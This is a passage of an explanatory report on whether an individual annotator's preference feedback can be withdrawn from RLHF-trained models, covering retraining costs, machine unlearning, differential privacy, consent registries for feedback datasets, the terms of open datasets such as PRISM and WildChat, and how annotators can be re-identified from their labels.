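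Participants at the meeting talked about credit in broad terms. "We are the intelligence, but we are invisible," said a worker from the United States, who objected to the common belief that data workers are poorly educated. A company could meet this demand for public recognition of the occupation without naming any individual in a model report. Dachwitz mentions no demand for a right to withdraw judgments from training. Organisers may reasonably see pay and safety as more urgent. They also have to address confidentiality clauses first, because many data workers aren't allowed to discuss their work with the people they would need to organise. An experienced worker from Venezuela advised newcomers to break their isolation by talking to others and gathering information.

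Data workers have received individual credit more often for describing their work than for doing it. The access-request audit lists five moderators as authors. DAIR's Data Workers' Inquiry publishes essays, comics and podcasts by workers. In a recent account, Susana Opazo in Chile describes filming her housework to train robots.

The firmest gains on data about workers have come through ordinary labour law. The 2024 agreement between Accenture and Google's help-page contractors, for example, rules out the kind of monitoring that noyb alleges at Outlier. Data Workers United also points to the works councils that employees have formed in Germany at TikTok, Majorel and Telus. A German works council has a legal say over any technical system that can monitor staff, so it can negotiate limits before the employer switches it on. But Outlier's freelancers wouldn't normally be able to elect a works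 council, because works councils represent employees.

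## Can one person's feedback be removed from a trained model?

A developer can remove one person's feedback by retraining the model without it. Other methods take less computation, but with most of them, the developer of a large language model either can't prove that the removal worked or has to prepare for it before training starts.

Suppose K-7712, the annotator in the earlier examples, withdraws and every company involved wants to help. K-7712's judgments are already in the stored record and the dataset copies, and they have influenced the reward model and the final chat model.

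### What deleting a record achieves

| Layer | What deletion achieves | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Stored record | Nobody can look up or reuse the judgment | Backups, and copies sent to clients |
| Dataset copies | Later training runs leave the judgment out | Copies that outsiders downloaded, and majority votes that counted it |
| Reward model | Deleting the record changes nothing; deleting the whole model stops it scoring new answers | Chat models that it has already trained |
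| Chat model | Deleting the record or the reward model changes nothing | The whole effect, until the developer retrains or unlearns |

The stored record and the dataset copies contain the judgment itself, so the companies can delete it if they can find every copy. The two models contain only the result of a calculation that the developer has already run, so deleting the judgment doesn't change them.

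The developer also cannot simply subtract K-7712's contribution from the parameters. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that training is incremental. Each record shifts the parameters slightly, and that shift affects every later update. Training also takes records in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models.

### Fifteen comparisons out of a hundred

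In this example, a simplified reward model learns only one number, which is how much higher it scores cautious answers about leftovers (A) than relaxed ones (B). It trains on 100 comparisons, of which 60 favour A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap that best fits these choices is ln(60/40), or 0.405. K-7712 made 15 of the comparisons and chose A every time.

| Training data | Choices for A and B | Fitted gap | Predicted preference for A |
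|---|---|---|---|
| 100 comparisons | 60 and 40 | 0.405 | 60% |
| The same without K-7712 | 45 and 40 | 0.118 | 53% |
| 100,000 comparisons | 60,000 and 40,000 | 0.40547 | 60% |
| The same without K-7712 | 59,985 and 40,000 | 0.40522 | 59.99% |

In the small dataset, K-7712 accounts for most of the gap. In the large one, the same 15 choices move it by about 0.00025.

Training the chat model can magnify the difference. Developers usually penalise a chat model for moving too far from its starting point. In the textbook version of this step, training multiplies the odds of a cautious answer over a relaxed one by e^(gap/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If the two answers start equally likely and β is 0.1, the finished model gives the cautious answer about 98% of the time with K-7712's records and 76% without them. With the large dataset, the figure is about 98% with or without them.

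Real reward models don't learn a separate number for each kind of answer. K-7712's choices about rice also affect the scores for answers about soup, and other people's choices about soup partly make up for K-7712's absence. An annotator who supplied most of the judgments in a small language could matter far more than you would expect from the figure of 15 in 100,000. But K-7712's withdrawal would change nothing if all 100 comparisons concerned the same pair of answers and the developer took a majority vote before training, because A would win 60 to 40 with K-7712's choices and 45 to 40 without them.

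### Retraining without the records

Retraining the model without the person's feedback gives the strongest guarantee of removal. Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning as a method that must produce the same possible models, with the same probabilities, as training without the data. Retraining meets this definition automatically.

It also costs less than people tend to assume, because feedback enters late in training. The developer can keep the pretrained model, which was trained without K-7712's choices, and repeat only the later stages. The Allen Institute for AI spent about 56 days training its largest Olmo 3 model on 1,024 processors, which *Olmo 3* (2025) estimates cost $2.75 million. Pretraining took about 47 of those days, and everything after it took nine, or roughly $440,000 at the same rate. Those nine days included repeated runs to find good settings, so a developer that already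 knew them would pay less.

For a cheaper model, *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that post-training took about 4,000 of 250,000 processor-hours, or €8,000 at the paper's price of €2 an hour. The leading companies don't publish comparable figures, and may well spend a larger share on post-training.

Repeating the pretraining as well would be wasteful, because it wouldn't help K-7712. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) estimates that pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model used 1,423 megawatt-hours of electricity, nearly three-quarters of the total for all the final training runs in the Olmo 3 series.

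Even €8,000 is a lot to spend on withdrawing 15 clicks, and a developer with thousands of contributors could face a new request every day. Most research on unlearning therefore focuses on cheaper methods.

### Splitting the data in advance

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into shards, training a separate model on each and combining their outputs by vote. If all of K-7712's records are in one of 20 shards, the developer retrains only that shard's model. The developer also trains each model on its shard one slice at a time and saves a copy before each new slice, so retraining can start from the last copy made before the model used K-7712's records.

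With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight withdrawals from a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 withdrawals from a dataset of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder image collection, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 withdrawals, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that drop in accuracy to about two points.

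The savings shrink as more people leave. Twenty random withdrawals affect about 13 of the 20 shards (20 × (1 − 0.95^20)). Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops helping at around three withdrawals per shard. By then, about 19 of the 20 models need retraining. To limit retraining, a developer can process requests in batches, or put the feedback of people most likely to withdraw in the same shard if it can predict who they are.

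Sharding also requires the developer to know which records belong to each person before training begins. If the developer had assigned K-7712's 15 comparisons at random, they would have ended up in about 11 different shards.

A developer could train 20 small reward models on feedback and average their scores. But the chat model learns from the average, so changing any one reward model affects the scores used to train the whole chat model. The developer would save time on retraining the reward model but would still have to repeat the reinforcement learning, which is probably more expensive.

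### Running training backwards

Approximate unlearning alters the existing model instead of training a new one. A common version, gradient ascent, reverses the direction of training so the model fits the withdrawn records less well. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) used it on a text-summarising model to undo the effect of records an attacker had planted. Removing about 1,000 of them takes 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor, with almost no loss of quality.

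The closest match to K-7712's case is *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), which covers both later layers. It reverses the effect of selected preference records on the reward model, then fine-tunes the chat model with the corrected scores. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) tested unlearning on models with up to 14 billion parameters, using datasets about harmful, useful and made-up answers.

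Both papers use unlearning to improve a model's answers. A developer with that aim can stop once the answers improve. K-7712 is asking for the model that would have existed without their feedback, which may give worse answers.

This makes it hard to know when to stop. In the worked example, gradient ascent on K-7712's choices lowers the gap from 0.405, and the developer should stop at 0.118, but nothing in the procedure marks that point. If the developer carries on, the gap falls below zero and the reward model starts to score relaxed answers higher, although most of the remaining choices favoured cautious ones. The stopping point in this example can be found with a pocket calculator, but for a language model the developer would have to retrain to find it.

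Researchers retrain models in experiments to see how closely a method that needs less computing matches the result. In one example from *RapidUn* (2025), a poisoned model answered a question about houseplants with science fiction and scored 169 on a measure of the planted content. One unlearning method cut the score to 55 and another to 19, while further training on clean data alone cut it to 101. Retraining and the paper's own method both produced ordinary advice about light and watering.

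K-7712's preference for caution is harder to spot than planted science fiction because most other choices in the dataset also favour caution. The same problem affects membership inference, another common test, in which an attacker tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. Researchers count the attacker's failure as a sign that the model has forgotten the record. But with 45 other choices for A in the dataset, the attacker might have failed before the unlearning too.

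Gradient ascent requires the withdrawn records, so a company that deletes them first can no longer use this method. It can still retrain the model, which requires only the remaining records.

### Where proofs exist

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but only for much simpler models. In *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) present a method for handling a series of withdrawals, each of which can cover everything one user contributed. With a fixed amount of extra training per withdrawal, the loss in performance stays within a limit however many people leave. The proof requires a "strongly convex" training objective, which roughly means that the quantity that training minimizes is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. They tested the method on logistic regression, a standard statistical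 model, using handwritten characters.

A large language model doesn't meet that condition, but part of a reward model could. If a developer freezes the language model inside the reward model and trains only a final scoring layer, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula becomes a form of logistic regression. Adding a standard penalty on large parameters makes the objective strongly convex. Such a guarantee might then cover the reward model, probably with some loss of accuracy, but it wouldn't extend to a chat model that had already learned from its scores.

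Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026), in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a user's data can be removed exactly from a model trained by reinforcement learning. They argue that approximate methods are risky for a company, because even one person showing that their data is still in the model may cause a scandal. Their algorithm adds noise so that a single user seldom changes the result. When someone withdraws, it checks whether the result would have been different without their data and redoes the affected training only if so.

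The expected computation for a withdrawal is a fraction ρ√(ln T) of that for full retraining, where T is the number of users and ρ limits how much one user can change the result. With a million users and ρ at 0.1, that is about 37%. A smaller ρ reduces the computation for withdrawals but slows learning.

The algorithm works only when the developer can list every possible situation and action in a table, which is infeasible for language. It also treats each user as one episode of training. K-7712 did not take part in any episode, but helped shape the reward model that scored all of them.

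### Estimating how much one person mattered

Before paying for any of this, a developer might want to know whether K-7712 made a difference. Influence functions estimate how the trained parameters would change if one record counted for slightly more. They combine the direction in which that record pushed the parameters with a measure of how firmly the whole dataset holds them in place:

influence of record i = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

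Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the record's penalty (the push) and H is the curvature of the average penalty over the dataset (the firmness). To estimate the effect of removing the record, the developer reverses the sign of this formula's result and divides by the number of records.

In the worked example, the model gives A a 60% chance, so each of K-7712's choices pushes with a force of 0.4. The total curvature of the 100 comparisons is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 24. Removing 15 choices should therefore lower the gap by 15 × 0.4 / 24, or 0.25. The true drop is 0.288, so the estimate is 13% too low. The method is most accurate when a person's choices have little effect on the model. With 100,000 comparisons, for example, the estimate and the true change are both 0.00025.

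In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Storing the full gradients for 100,000 records would take up to 16 terabytes, so they compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. The compression took 11.1 hours, and calculating the influence of every record then took 92 seconds.

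The researchers used the results to search one of Anthropic's public preference datasets for records that led the reward model to favour long answers. Human checkers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious records to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 picked at random.

The method can evidently find bad records, but its predictions of the effect of removing one annotator are less certain, because calculating the exact influence in a large language model to check them isn't feasible. Min and colleagues also warn that the error may grow with model size. A developer could still add up the estimates for K-7712's records and retrain early if the total looked large. It would then have to delete the compressed gradients too, since it calculated them from K-7712's choices.

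### Limiting everyone's influence from the start

Differential privacy restricts how much any person can affect a model in the first place. The user-level version treats all of one person's records as a unit. It requires that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one user's data, and any set of outcomes O:

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

M is the training procedure and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. A smaller ε gives more protection. At ε = 3, one person's data can make an outcome at most about 20 times as likely. At ε = 8, the limit rises to nearly 3,000 times, which is not very reassuring.

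The simplest way to get this protection is to flip some choices at random, but this works badly for people who contribute a lot. To protect 50 choices by one annotator at ε = 8, the developer could keep each true choice only 54% of the time, and at 50% the recorded choices would be random.

*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) does better by averaging each user's effect on the model, leaving out unusual users and adding noise. The method was tested on summaries of Reddit posts, using 50 choices from each of 1,800 users. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those from a model with no preference training. The private model won 63% of the time at ε = 8, but less than half the time at ε = 3, where the developer would have been better off without the feedback. Larger datasets should help, because the same protection then needs relatively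 less noise.

The guarantee covers only the choices. Zhang and colleagues treat the prompts and answers as public, which works for K-7712 but not for the chat user who pasted a tenancy agreement into a prompt.

Differential privacy has the advantage of carrying over to the chat model. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, protect only the training of the reward model and derive the chat model from it. The protection holds whatever the developer does with the reward model, as long as the developer doesn't use the original choices again. In tests on Anthropic's preference data with a small Gemma model, their method worked better than earlier private methods.

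Researchers disagree about whether a model trained with differential privacy still needs unlearning. Bourtoule and colleagues say it does, because unlearning must remove a record's whole contribution, and differential privacy allows each record a small one. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) uses a looser standard, which requires only that the model be statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without the record. A differentially private model meets that standard for any single record without an update. User-level differential privacy would do the same for all of one person's feedback, but the guarantee weakens as more people withdraw. Ten withdrawals at ε = 3 amount to ε = 30 for the group, which guarantees practically nothing.

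Leaving the model unchanged also avoids a privacy problem that retraining creates. Someone who compares the model before and after a withdrawal may be able to work out what the person who withdrew had contributed. In the small example, the score for cautious answers drops after K-7712 leaves, so K-7712 must have favoured caution. Processing many withdrawals together makes it harder to work out what any one person contributed.

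### Models with removable parts

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a language model from modules that a developer can remove. Each data owner starts from the same public model, freezes it and trains an extra module on their own data. A router then selects the modules for each piece of text. Since no other part of the model learned from an owner's data, taking out their module removes the data's influence completely, without retraining.

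The full version, developed at the Allen Institute for AI with several universities, combined a public module with seven others, for material such as news, mathematics and Reddit posts. It averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on its performance on other tasks.

This flexibility has drawbacks. In a smaller test, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together, with about twice the computing, scored 51.5. A three-module version of FlexOlmo also needed 2.5 times as much computing to run as a conventional model with the same training budget.

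Each module covers a dataset rather than a person. Each was trained on 50 billion tokens (word fragments), and 15 clicks would be too little data to train one. A developer could give each vendor or project its own module, but if K-7712 withdrew, the developer would have to retrain the project's module or lose everyone else's work on it.

FlexOlmo's design also works less well for later training stages. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Separately, Merge Together* that post-training worked badly when the shared parts of the model were frozen, as FlexOlmo's guarantee requires. They instead let these stages change the shared parts, then averaged the changed parts across modules. If the developer removes a module, traces of its data remain in the average unless the developer has kept the separate versions and averages them again without that module's version.

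Their model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 from retraining everything, and a developer can replace one module without retraining the others. But they used example answers and automatic checks instead of human preferences, so it isn't clear whether modules would work for data like K-7712's.

The methods differ in what they would let a company truthfully tell K-7712.

| Method | What the company could say |
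|---|---|
| Retraining | "This model has never used your choices." |
| Sharding | "The reward model no longer depends on your choices. The chat model will follow when we retrain it." |
| Gradient ascent | "We changed the model to fit your choices less well, and our tests found no trace of them." |
| Influence functions | "We estimate that your choices made this much difference. They are still there." |
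| User-level differential privacy | "We limited how much your choices could affect the model." |
| Modules | "We took out everything we learned from your project." |

### Removing half of the annotators

Removing a group can have a much larger effect than removing one person. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

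The researchers used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random selections of that person's ratings, and then split the annotators at the median. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so filtering out the less consistent half makes the combined judgment stricter.

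To see how this affects labels, they repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, using only the consistent half changed the labels of 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent half changed 11. As far as I know, PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be only 11%. The two counts total 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine both filters. Keeping a random half would also change the labels of some close cases.

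The result does show that removing annotators can change the labels when those who leave share a tendency. Contributors who withdraw for a common reason could have the same effect. In the worked example, if a campaign persuaded cautious annotators to leave, 21 withdrawn choices would be enough to turn the 60 to 40 majority into a 39 to 40 minority. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) makes the broader point that even perfect unlearning can change a model in ways its owner doesn't want. A developer that honours withdrawals should therefore check which annotators remain.

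This result is little evidence about the effect of removing K-7712 alone, because the filter removed about 50 people. Each label depended on only five votes, so one withdrawal could turn a vote of three to two into a tie, but Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test that. They also didn't train reward models on the filtered data, and they leave open whether filtering would improve those models.

They also found that in PRISM, a second dataset, the typical annotator gave clearly different scores to more than half of the near-identical items they rated. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. When judgments are this unstable, asking the annotator again could change the data as much as removing the rating. The choice about reheating rice is probably more stable, because one answer is unsafe.

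### Is the next version soon enough?

Besides cost, another argument against promising to remove one person from an existing model is that nobody can confirm the removal by examining the model. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that models trained on the same data can have different parameters, and that models trained on different data can have the same ones. The chance differences between two training runs would almost certainly hide a change of 0.00025. K-7712 would have to trust the company's claim, which a company that had done nothing could also make.

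Developers keep replacing their models, and leaving withdrawn records out of the next version's training data takes almost no extra work. GPT-6 Astra reached the EU market less than nine months after GPT-5.2, so the wait for a model trained without those records can be short. Preference data also goes out of date quickly, so the developer might not have used K-7712's choices again in any case.

Leaving K-7712's feedback out of the next version only works if the developer starts from a pretrained model that never used it. If the developer continues training the old chat model, the new version keeps K-7712's influence. Some of that influence can also return indirectly if the old reward model scores new answers or the old chat model writes training examples for the new one. Both shortcuts are convenient, so a company that promises to leave someone out of the next version should say whether it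 uses them.

Removing someone's feedback also means withdrawing the old version of the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

I think the reply succeeds for most annotators. K-7712's 15 choices do no harm by staying for a few months in a model that hardly reflects them, and an expensive attempt at unlearning would give K-7712 no result they could check. The reply is less convincing for a chat user whose private text the model can repeat, because someone might extract the text during the wait. That user needs the company to block the text immediately, even if full removal has to wait.

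A useful promise to remove someone's feedback would include dates for deleting the stored copies, training the first model without them, and retiring the old model. If the developer had kept a list of the records used in training, an auditor could then check it against the list of withdrawals.

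## Can a feedback dataset record who contributed without exposing them?

A developer can leave a contributor's judgments out of the next training run only if it knows which judgments that person made. It needs the same information to give contributors credit. But companies often remove this information to protect contributors' privacy, which leaves contributors unable to withdraw.

Medical researchers usually keep track of participants without exposing them by putting a code on each record and storing the list that links codes to people separately. The same compromise could work for feedback as long as the dataset's owner knows everyone who has a copy, but it mostly fails for data that anyone can download. Its safety also depends on how securely the list is stored.

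### A design that keeps the link

Suppose the vendor in the rice example wants to sell its data and still let people withdraw. It could set up the following system.

1. **Give each person a different code for each project.** A registry, meaning a small office that handles identities, feeds a person's account number and the project's name into a keyed hash. This is a function whose output looks random and which nobody can reproduce without a secret key. The same annotator is K-7712 in the kitchen project and, say, R-0394 in a project on tenancy law. A developer that buys both datasets can't tell from the codes that one person worked on both.
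2. **Keep the key away from the data.** The registry holds names, account numbers and the secret key, but no judgments. The staff who prepare datasets see codes and judgments, but no names. The registry could be part of the vendor's payroll department, which needs the names anyway, or an outside body that contributors trust more, such as a university or a union.
3. **Record what the person agreed to.** Each code points to a consent record, which gives the version of the terms and the uses the person permits. If the terms change, the old version still governs the old judgments unless the person agrees otherwise.
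4. **Keep a revocation list.** This contains the numbers of withdrawn records, the date, and whether the person wants the company to stop using them, delete them or remove their effect on a model.
5. **Number every release of the dataset.** A release never changes after it comes out. Withdrawals lead to a new release, and developers note which release each model used.
6. **Oblige recipients to keep up.** Their contract requires them to check the revocation list before each training run, replace an old release within 30 days, confirm that they have deleted it, and impose the same duties on anyone they pass the data to.

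K-7712's consent record might look like this.

| Field | K-7712's entry |
|---|---|
| Terms accepted | Version 4, on 3 March 2026 |
| Train reward models and chat models | Yes |
| Publish the choices | Yes |
| Publish the written comments | No |
| Train a model to imitate this annotator | No |
| Military use | No |
| Credit | Pseudonym, on a list that doesn't link to records |
| Last date for withdrawal | 3 March 2028 |

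The name used to credit a contributor has to differ from their code in the data. If a contributor with the code K-7712 put it on a CV, anyone with the dataset could look up every judgment they made in that project.

A project that relies on volunteers could do without a registry of names. When someone joins, their device generates a long random secret and sends the project only a hash of it, which becomes their code. To withdraw, they reveal the secret, and the project checks that it hashes to their code. There is no list of names to steal, but a volunteer who loses the secret can no longer withdraw. This method suits paid annotators less well, because the vendor needs their names to pay them.

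### One withdrawal from start to finish

Suppose the vendor sold the dataset to a developer, licensed it to a university and later published the choices online. On 1 September, K-7712 asks to withdraw all 15 comparisons. The registry checks K-7712's identity, works out the code for the kitchen project and adds the 15 record numbers to the revocation list. The vendor then issues release 8, which has 99,985 comparisons instead of 100,000.

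| Who has release 7 | What happens next | Where K-7712's choices remain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Installs release 8 and confirms that it has deleted release 7 | In the effect on models it has already trained |
| The university | Does the same, unless the researcher who signed the licence has left | Possibly on an old computer |
| People who downloaded the public copy | Nothing, because nobody knows who they are | In every copy they kept |
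| A website that merged the data into a larger collection | Nothing, until its maintainers notice release 8 | In the collection and all copies of it |

The registry and the vendor have done everything they promised, but K-7712's choices are still in circulation. Even with a complete list of recipients, full removal is far from certain. If ten recipients each have an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

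Withdrawing can also draw attention to the records, because anyone who has both releases can see which 15 comparisons are missing. As with retraining, handling many withdrawals together would make each person's records harder to pick out, but a record that contains someone's phone number can't be left public for months until the next release.

Other fields have built systems like this. UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million volunteers, gives each research project its own set of participant codes and tells researchers which participants have withdrawn. The Stack, a collection of source code that the BigCode project released in 2022, lets programmers check whether it includes their code and ask to have that code removed. The dataset's terms require users to update to the latest usable release.

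UK Biobank has also moved researchers to an online platform where they analyse the data without downloading it. This addresses copying much better than a promise to delete the data does. A data vendor could do the same by letting developers train reward models on its servers. Developers would probably resist, because they would have to put an unreleased model on the vendor's servers.

### What open feedback datasets do

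*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) documents the dataset's consent process unusually well. The researchers paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. To study how preferences differ between people, they used a code to link each rating to a survey profile with the person's age, religion, job status and other details.

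Participants could withdraw their data for 14 days after submitting it. Data collection ended on 22 December 2023, so the last window closed around 5 January 2024, and the paper came out in April. One advantage of this seemingly short window is that anyone who withdrew in time presumably did so before there were any public copies to track down.

Under the published dataset's terms, people can also request removal through a form, and the team promises to act within 30 days of verifying their identity. The same terms commit the team to making no further updates, though it presumably means to make an exception for removals. Allowing removals conflicts with other scientists' need for an unchanged dataset to reproduce a result. Numbered releases help, but reproducing an old result may still require records that somebody has since withdrawn.

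Verifying a participant is difficult because the team says it collected no contact details. It recruited people through the research platform Prolific, which knows its workers' identities and so can, in effect, link participants' records to them. A participant could presumably prove who they are by writing from their Prolific account.

PRISM's licence is also broader than its consent form. Participants read that the team would use their data for research and release it publicly "for future research". The team published the participants' writing under a Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY), which allows commercial use, and its terms let people use the dataset to develop AI models. A company could train a commercial chatbot on participants' prompts without breaching that licence, although the form hadn't mentioned this use. A consent record that listed permitted uses would have shown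 the mismatch before release.

*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) presents a browser extension that collects volunteers' chats with several models for a public dataset. The extension gives each user a random code and doesn't ask for a name. It keeps chats on the user's device for 24 hours before uploading them, so the user can delete any of them first. A banner shows when the extension is recording and lets the user pause it. After upload, users can ask for removal through a contact form.

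Users have to supply their code to prove that the chats are theirs. If the published records contain the same code, anyone could copy it from the dataset and have another person's chats removed. Publishing only a hash of the code would prevent this.

Two other large releases rely on terms that people accept in return for free access to models. WildChat (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains a million conversations with ChatGPT. LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from the website behind Chatbot Arena, now called Arena.

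| Dataset | What contributors agreed to | Identifier | Licence and credit | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Research use and public release of coded data | Code linked to a survey profile | CC BY for human text, non-commercial for model answers; thanks annotators as a group | Email within 14 days; removal form after release |
| ShareLM plugin | Public release under an open licence | Random code, with optional age, country and gender | Most permissive licence each model allows; plans to show users how much they contributed | Delete within 24 hours; contact form afterwards |
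| WildChat | Collection and publication of chats and technical details | Hashed internet address | Open data licence; users are anonymous | Terms allow the researchers to keep data as long as necessary |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Collection and distribution of chats | None for the user | Its own licence, which bans passing the data on; users are anonymous | Recipients must delete conversations if the publisher asks |

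Of these datasets, only LMSYS-Chat-1M places a duty on recipients like the one in the design above, but it has no user codes, so contributors would have to find their own conversations by searching for what they wrote. WildChat's hashed internet addresses group a user's chats while the address stays the same, but they hide the address less well than they seem to. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older, still common kind, so unless the researchers mixed in a secret value, a computer can hash all of them and look for a match.

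Chatbot Arena's earlier release of 33,000 conversations includes users' votes and a code for each voter. This makes the data more useful for studying preferences, but it also makes one person's records easier to find.

The largest volunteer project of this kind was OpenAssistant, which the German non-profit LAION started in 2022. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 13,500 volunteers and 461,292 quality ratings. Volunteers earned places on a public leaderboard, which credited them without requiring their real names.

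Meta's more recent Community Alignment dataset aims to represent a wider range of preferences, as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) explains. About 15,000 people in five countries took part through the polling company YouGov, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Both datasets have a code for each contributor, so their publishers could find one person's records. But their licences let anyone copy and republish the data, so even if a publisher removed those records promptly, most copies would still contain them.

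Open licences make withdrawal harder in law as well as in practice. Nobody can revoke a CC BY licence for people who already have the data and follow its conditions. A contributor may still have data protection rights against those people, because the licence doesn't cover privacy, but would have to find them first. Credit is easier to take back. CC BY lets the licensor require reusers to remove the licensor's name where reasonably practicable. PRISM's suggested citation names the 12 researchers and none of the participants, so participants have no such credit to remove.

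### Has anyone withdrawn?

There seems to be no published count of withdrawals from any of these datasets. Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't report any removals from ShareLM. In their test, half of the ten participants used the extension's menu to rate or delete conversations, but the researchers don't report the two separately. In PRISM, 104 of the 1,500 participants have survey answers in the dataset but no conversations, so they apparently dropped out without withdrawing their data.

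This could mean that contributors are content, have forgotten about the data, or don't know how to ask. A publisher could help show which by reporting, with each release, how many people asked to withdraw and how many of them it could identify.

### How terms get lost when datasets merge

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also maintain the ShareLM collection, which combines the extension's chats with other people's datasets, including PRISM, WildChat and Chatbot Arena. In 2024 it had over 2.3 million conversations. Its common format has fields for each conversation's source and, where one exists, a user code, but none for the terms the contributor accepted. The team asks users to check the original licences. If Kirk and colleagues removed a participant's data from PRISM, somebody would also have to remove it from the ShareLM collection, and then from anything built with that collection.

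Licences are much simpler than individual consent, but even they often go missing. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) traced the history of more than 1,800 text datasets and compared the licences it found with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets, and their error rates exceeded 50%. A developer who relies on these sites may believe it has permission for a commercial use that the dataset's makers ruled out.

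*Consent in Crisis* (2024), a later audit by the same group, covered 14,000 web domains and found that a site's written terms often didn't match the file that specifies what automated crawlers may collect. A feedback dataset could easily develop the same mismatch if lawyers maintain its terms and engineers maintain its consent fields. The vendor can reduce that risk by generating both from one consent record.

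These audits covered licences and website permissions, so they don't show how often developers ignore the wishes of individual annotators. But they suggest that a complicated consent record is unlikely to survive several rounds of copying unless software checks it automatically. For example, a training program could reject any feedback record without a valid consent field. This would protect contributors from careless developers, though a developer could delete the check.

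*The Future of Open Human Feedback* (2024), by Don-Yehiya, Choshen, Abend and many others, proposes replacing one-off datasets with a shared pool that keeps growing. People would give feedback on specialised models they use themselves, and those models would improve in return. Such a pool would suit withdrawal better than a fixed release, because developers would want the latest version for its new feedback, and that version would also reflect any withdrawals.

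### Recognising annotators by their habits

A code hides a person's name but shows which records came from the same person. Those records may be enough to recognise them.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could tell annotators apart. In one of the study's datasets, four annotators read the same pairs of sentences, decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each decision in their own words. The researchers trained a classifier on the annotations for 250 pairs, then had it guess who had made each annotation for another 250. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

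Features of writing style, such as length and the use of words like "might", were enough to identify the annotator 50.2% of the time. An embedding, which represents the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers, did worse at 41.9%, because it mostly captured what the sentences were about. The researchers therefore tried to remove the subject matter:

r = a − (a · q)q

Here *a* is the embedding of the annotator's decision and explanation, and *q* is the embedding of the sentence pair, scaled to length 1. The product a · q measures how far *a* points in the same direction as *q*. Subtracting the part of *a* that lies along *q* leaves *r*, which should reflect the sentences less and the annotator more. The classifier was right 56.5% of the time when it used *r*.

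The researchers then averaged *r* over many annotations by the same person. The topic changes between annotations, so its effects tend to cancel out, while the person's habits remain. With groups of 50 annotations, accuracy rose to 96.4%. The second dataset, in which four annotators judged whether sentences were paraphrases, gave even clearer results. Annotators were still almost perfectly recognisable after the researchers removed the parts of the embeddings that surface style could predict, so tidying punctuation and sentence length wouldn't hide them.

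This is a much easier task than finding K-7712 in a real workforce. The classifier only had to choose among four people, and it had already seen 250 annotations by each. Many of the test groups must also have overlapped, because the researchers drew 160 groups of 50 from only 250 annotations per person. Accuracy would presumably fall with thousands of candidates, though Chen and colleagues didn't test that. An attacker would also need writing they already knew was K-7712's.

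Most preference data consists of clicks, which reveal less than explanations do, but ratings can also identify people. In 2008, Narayanan and Shmatikov studied film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They showed that eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of the subscribers in the dataset, even if two of the eight were wrong.

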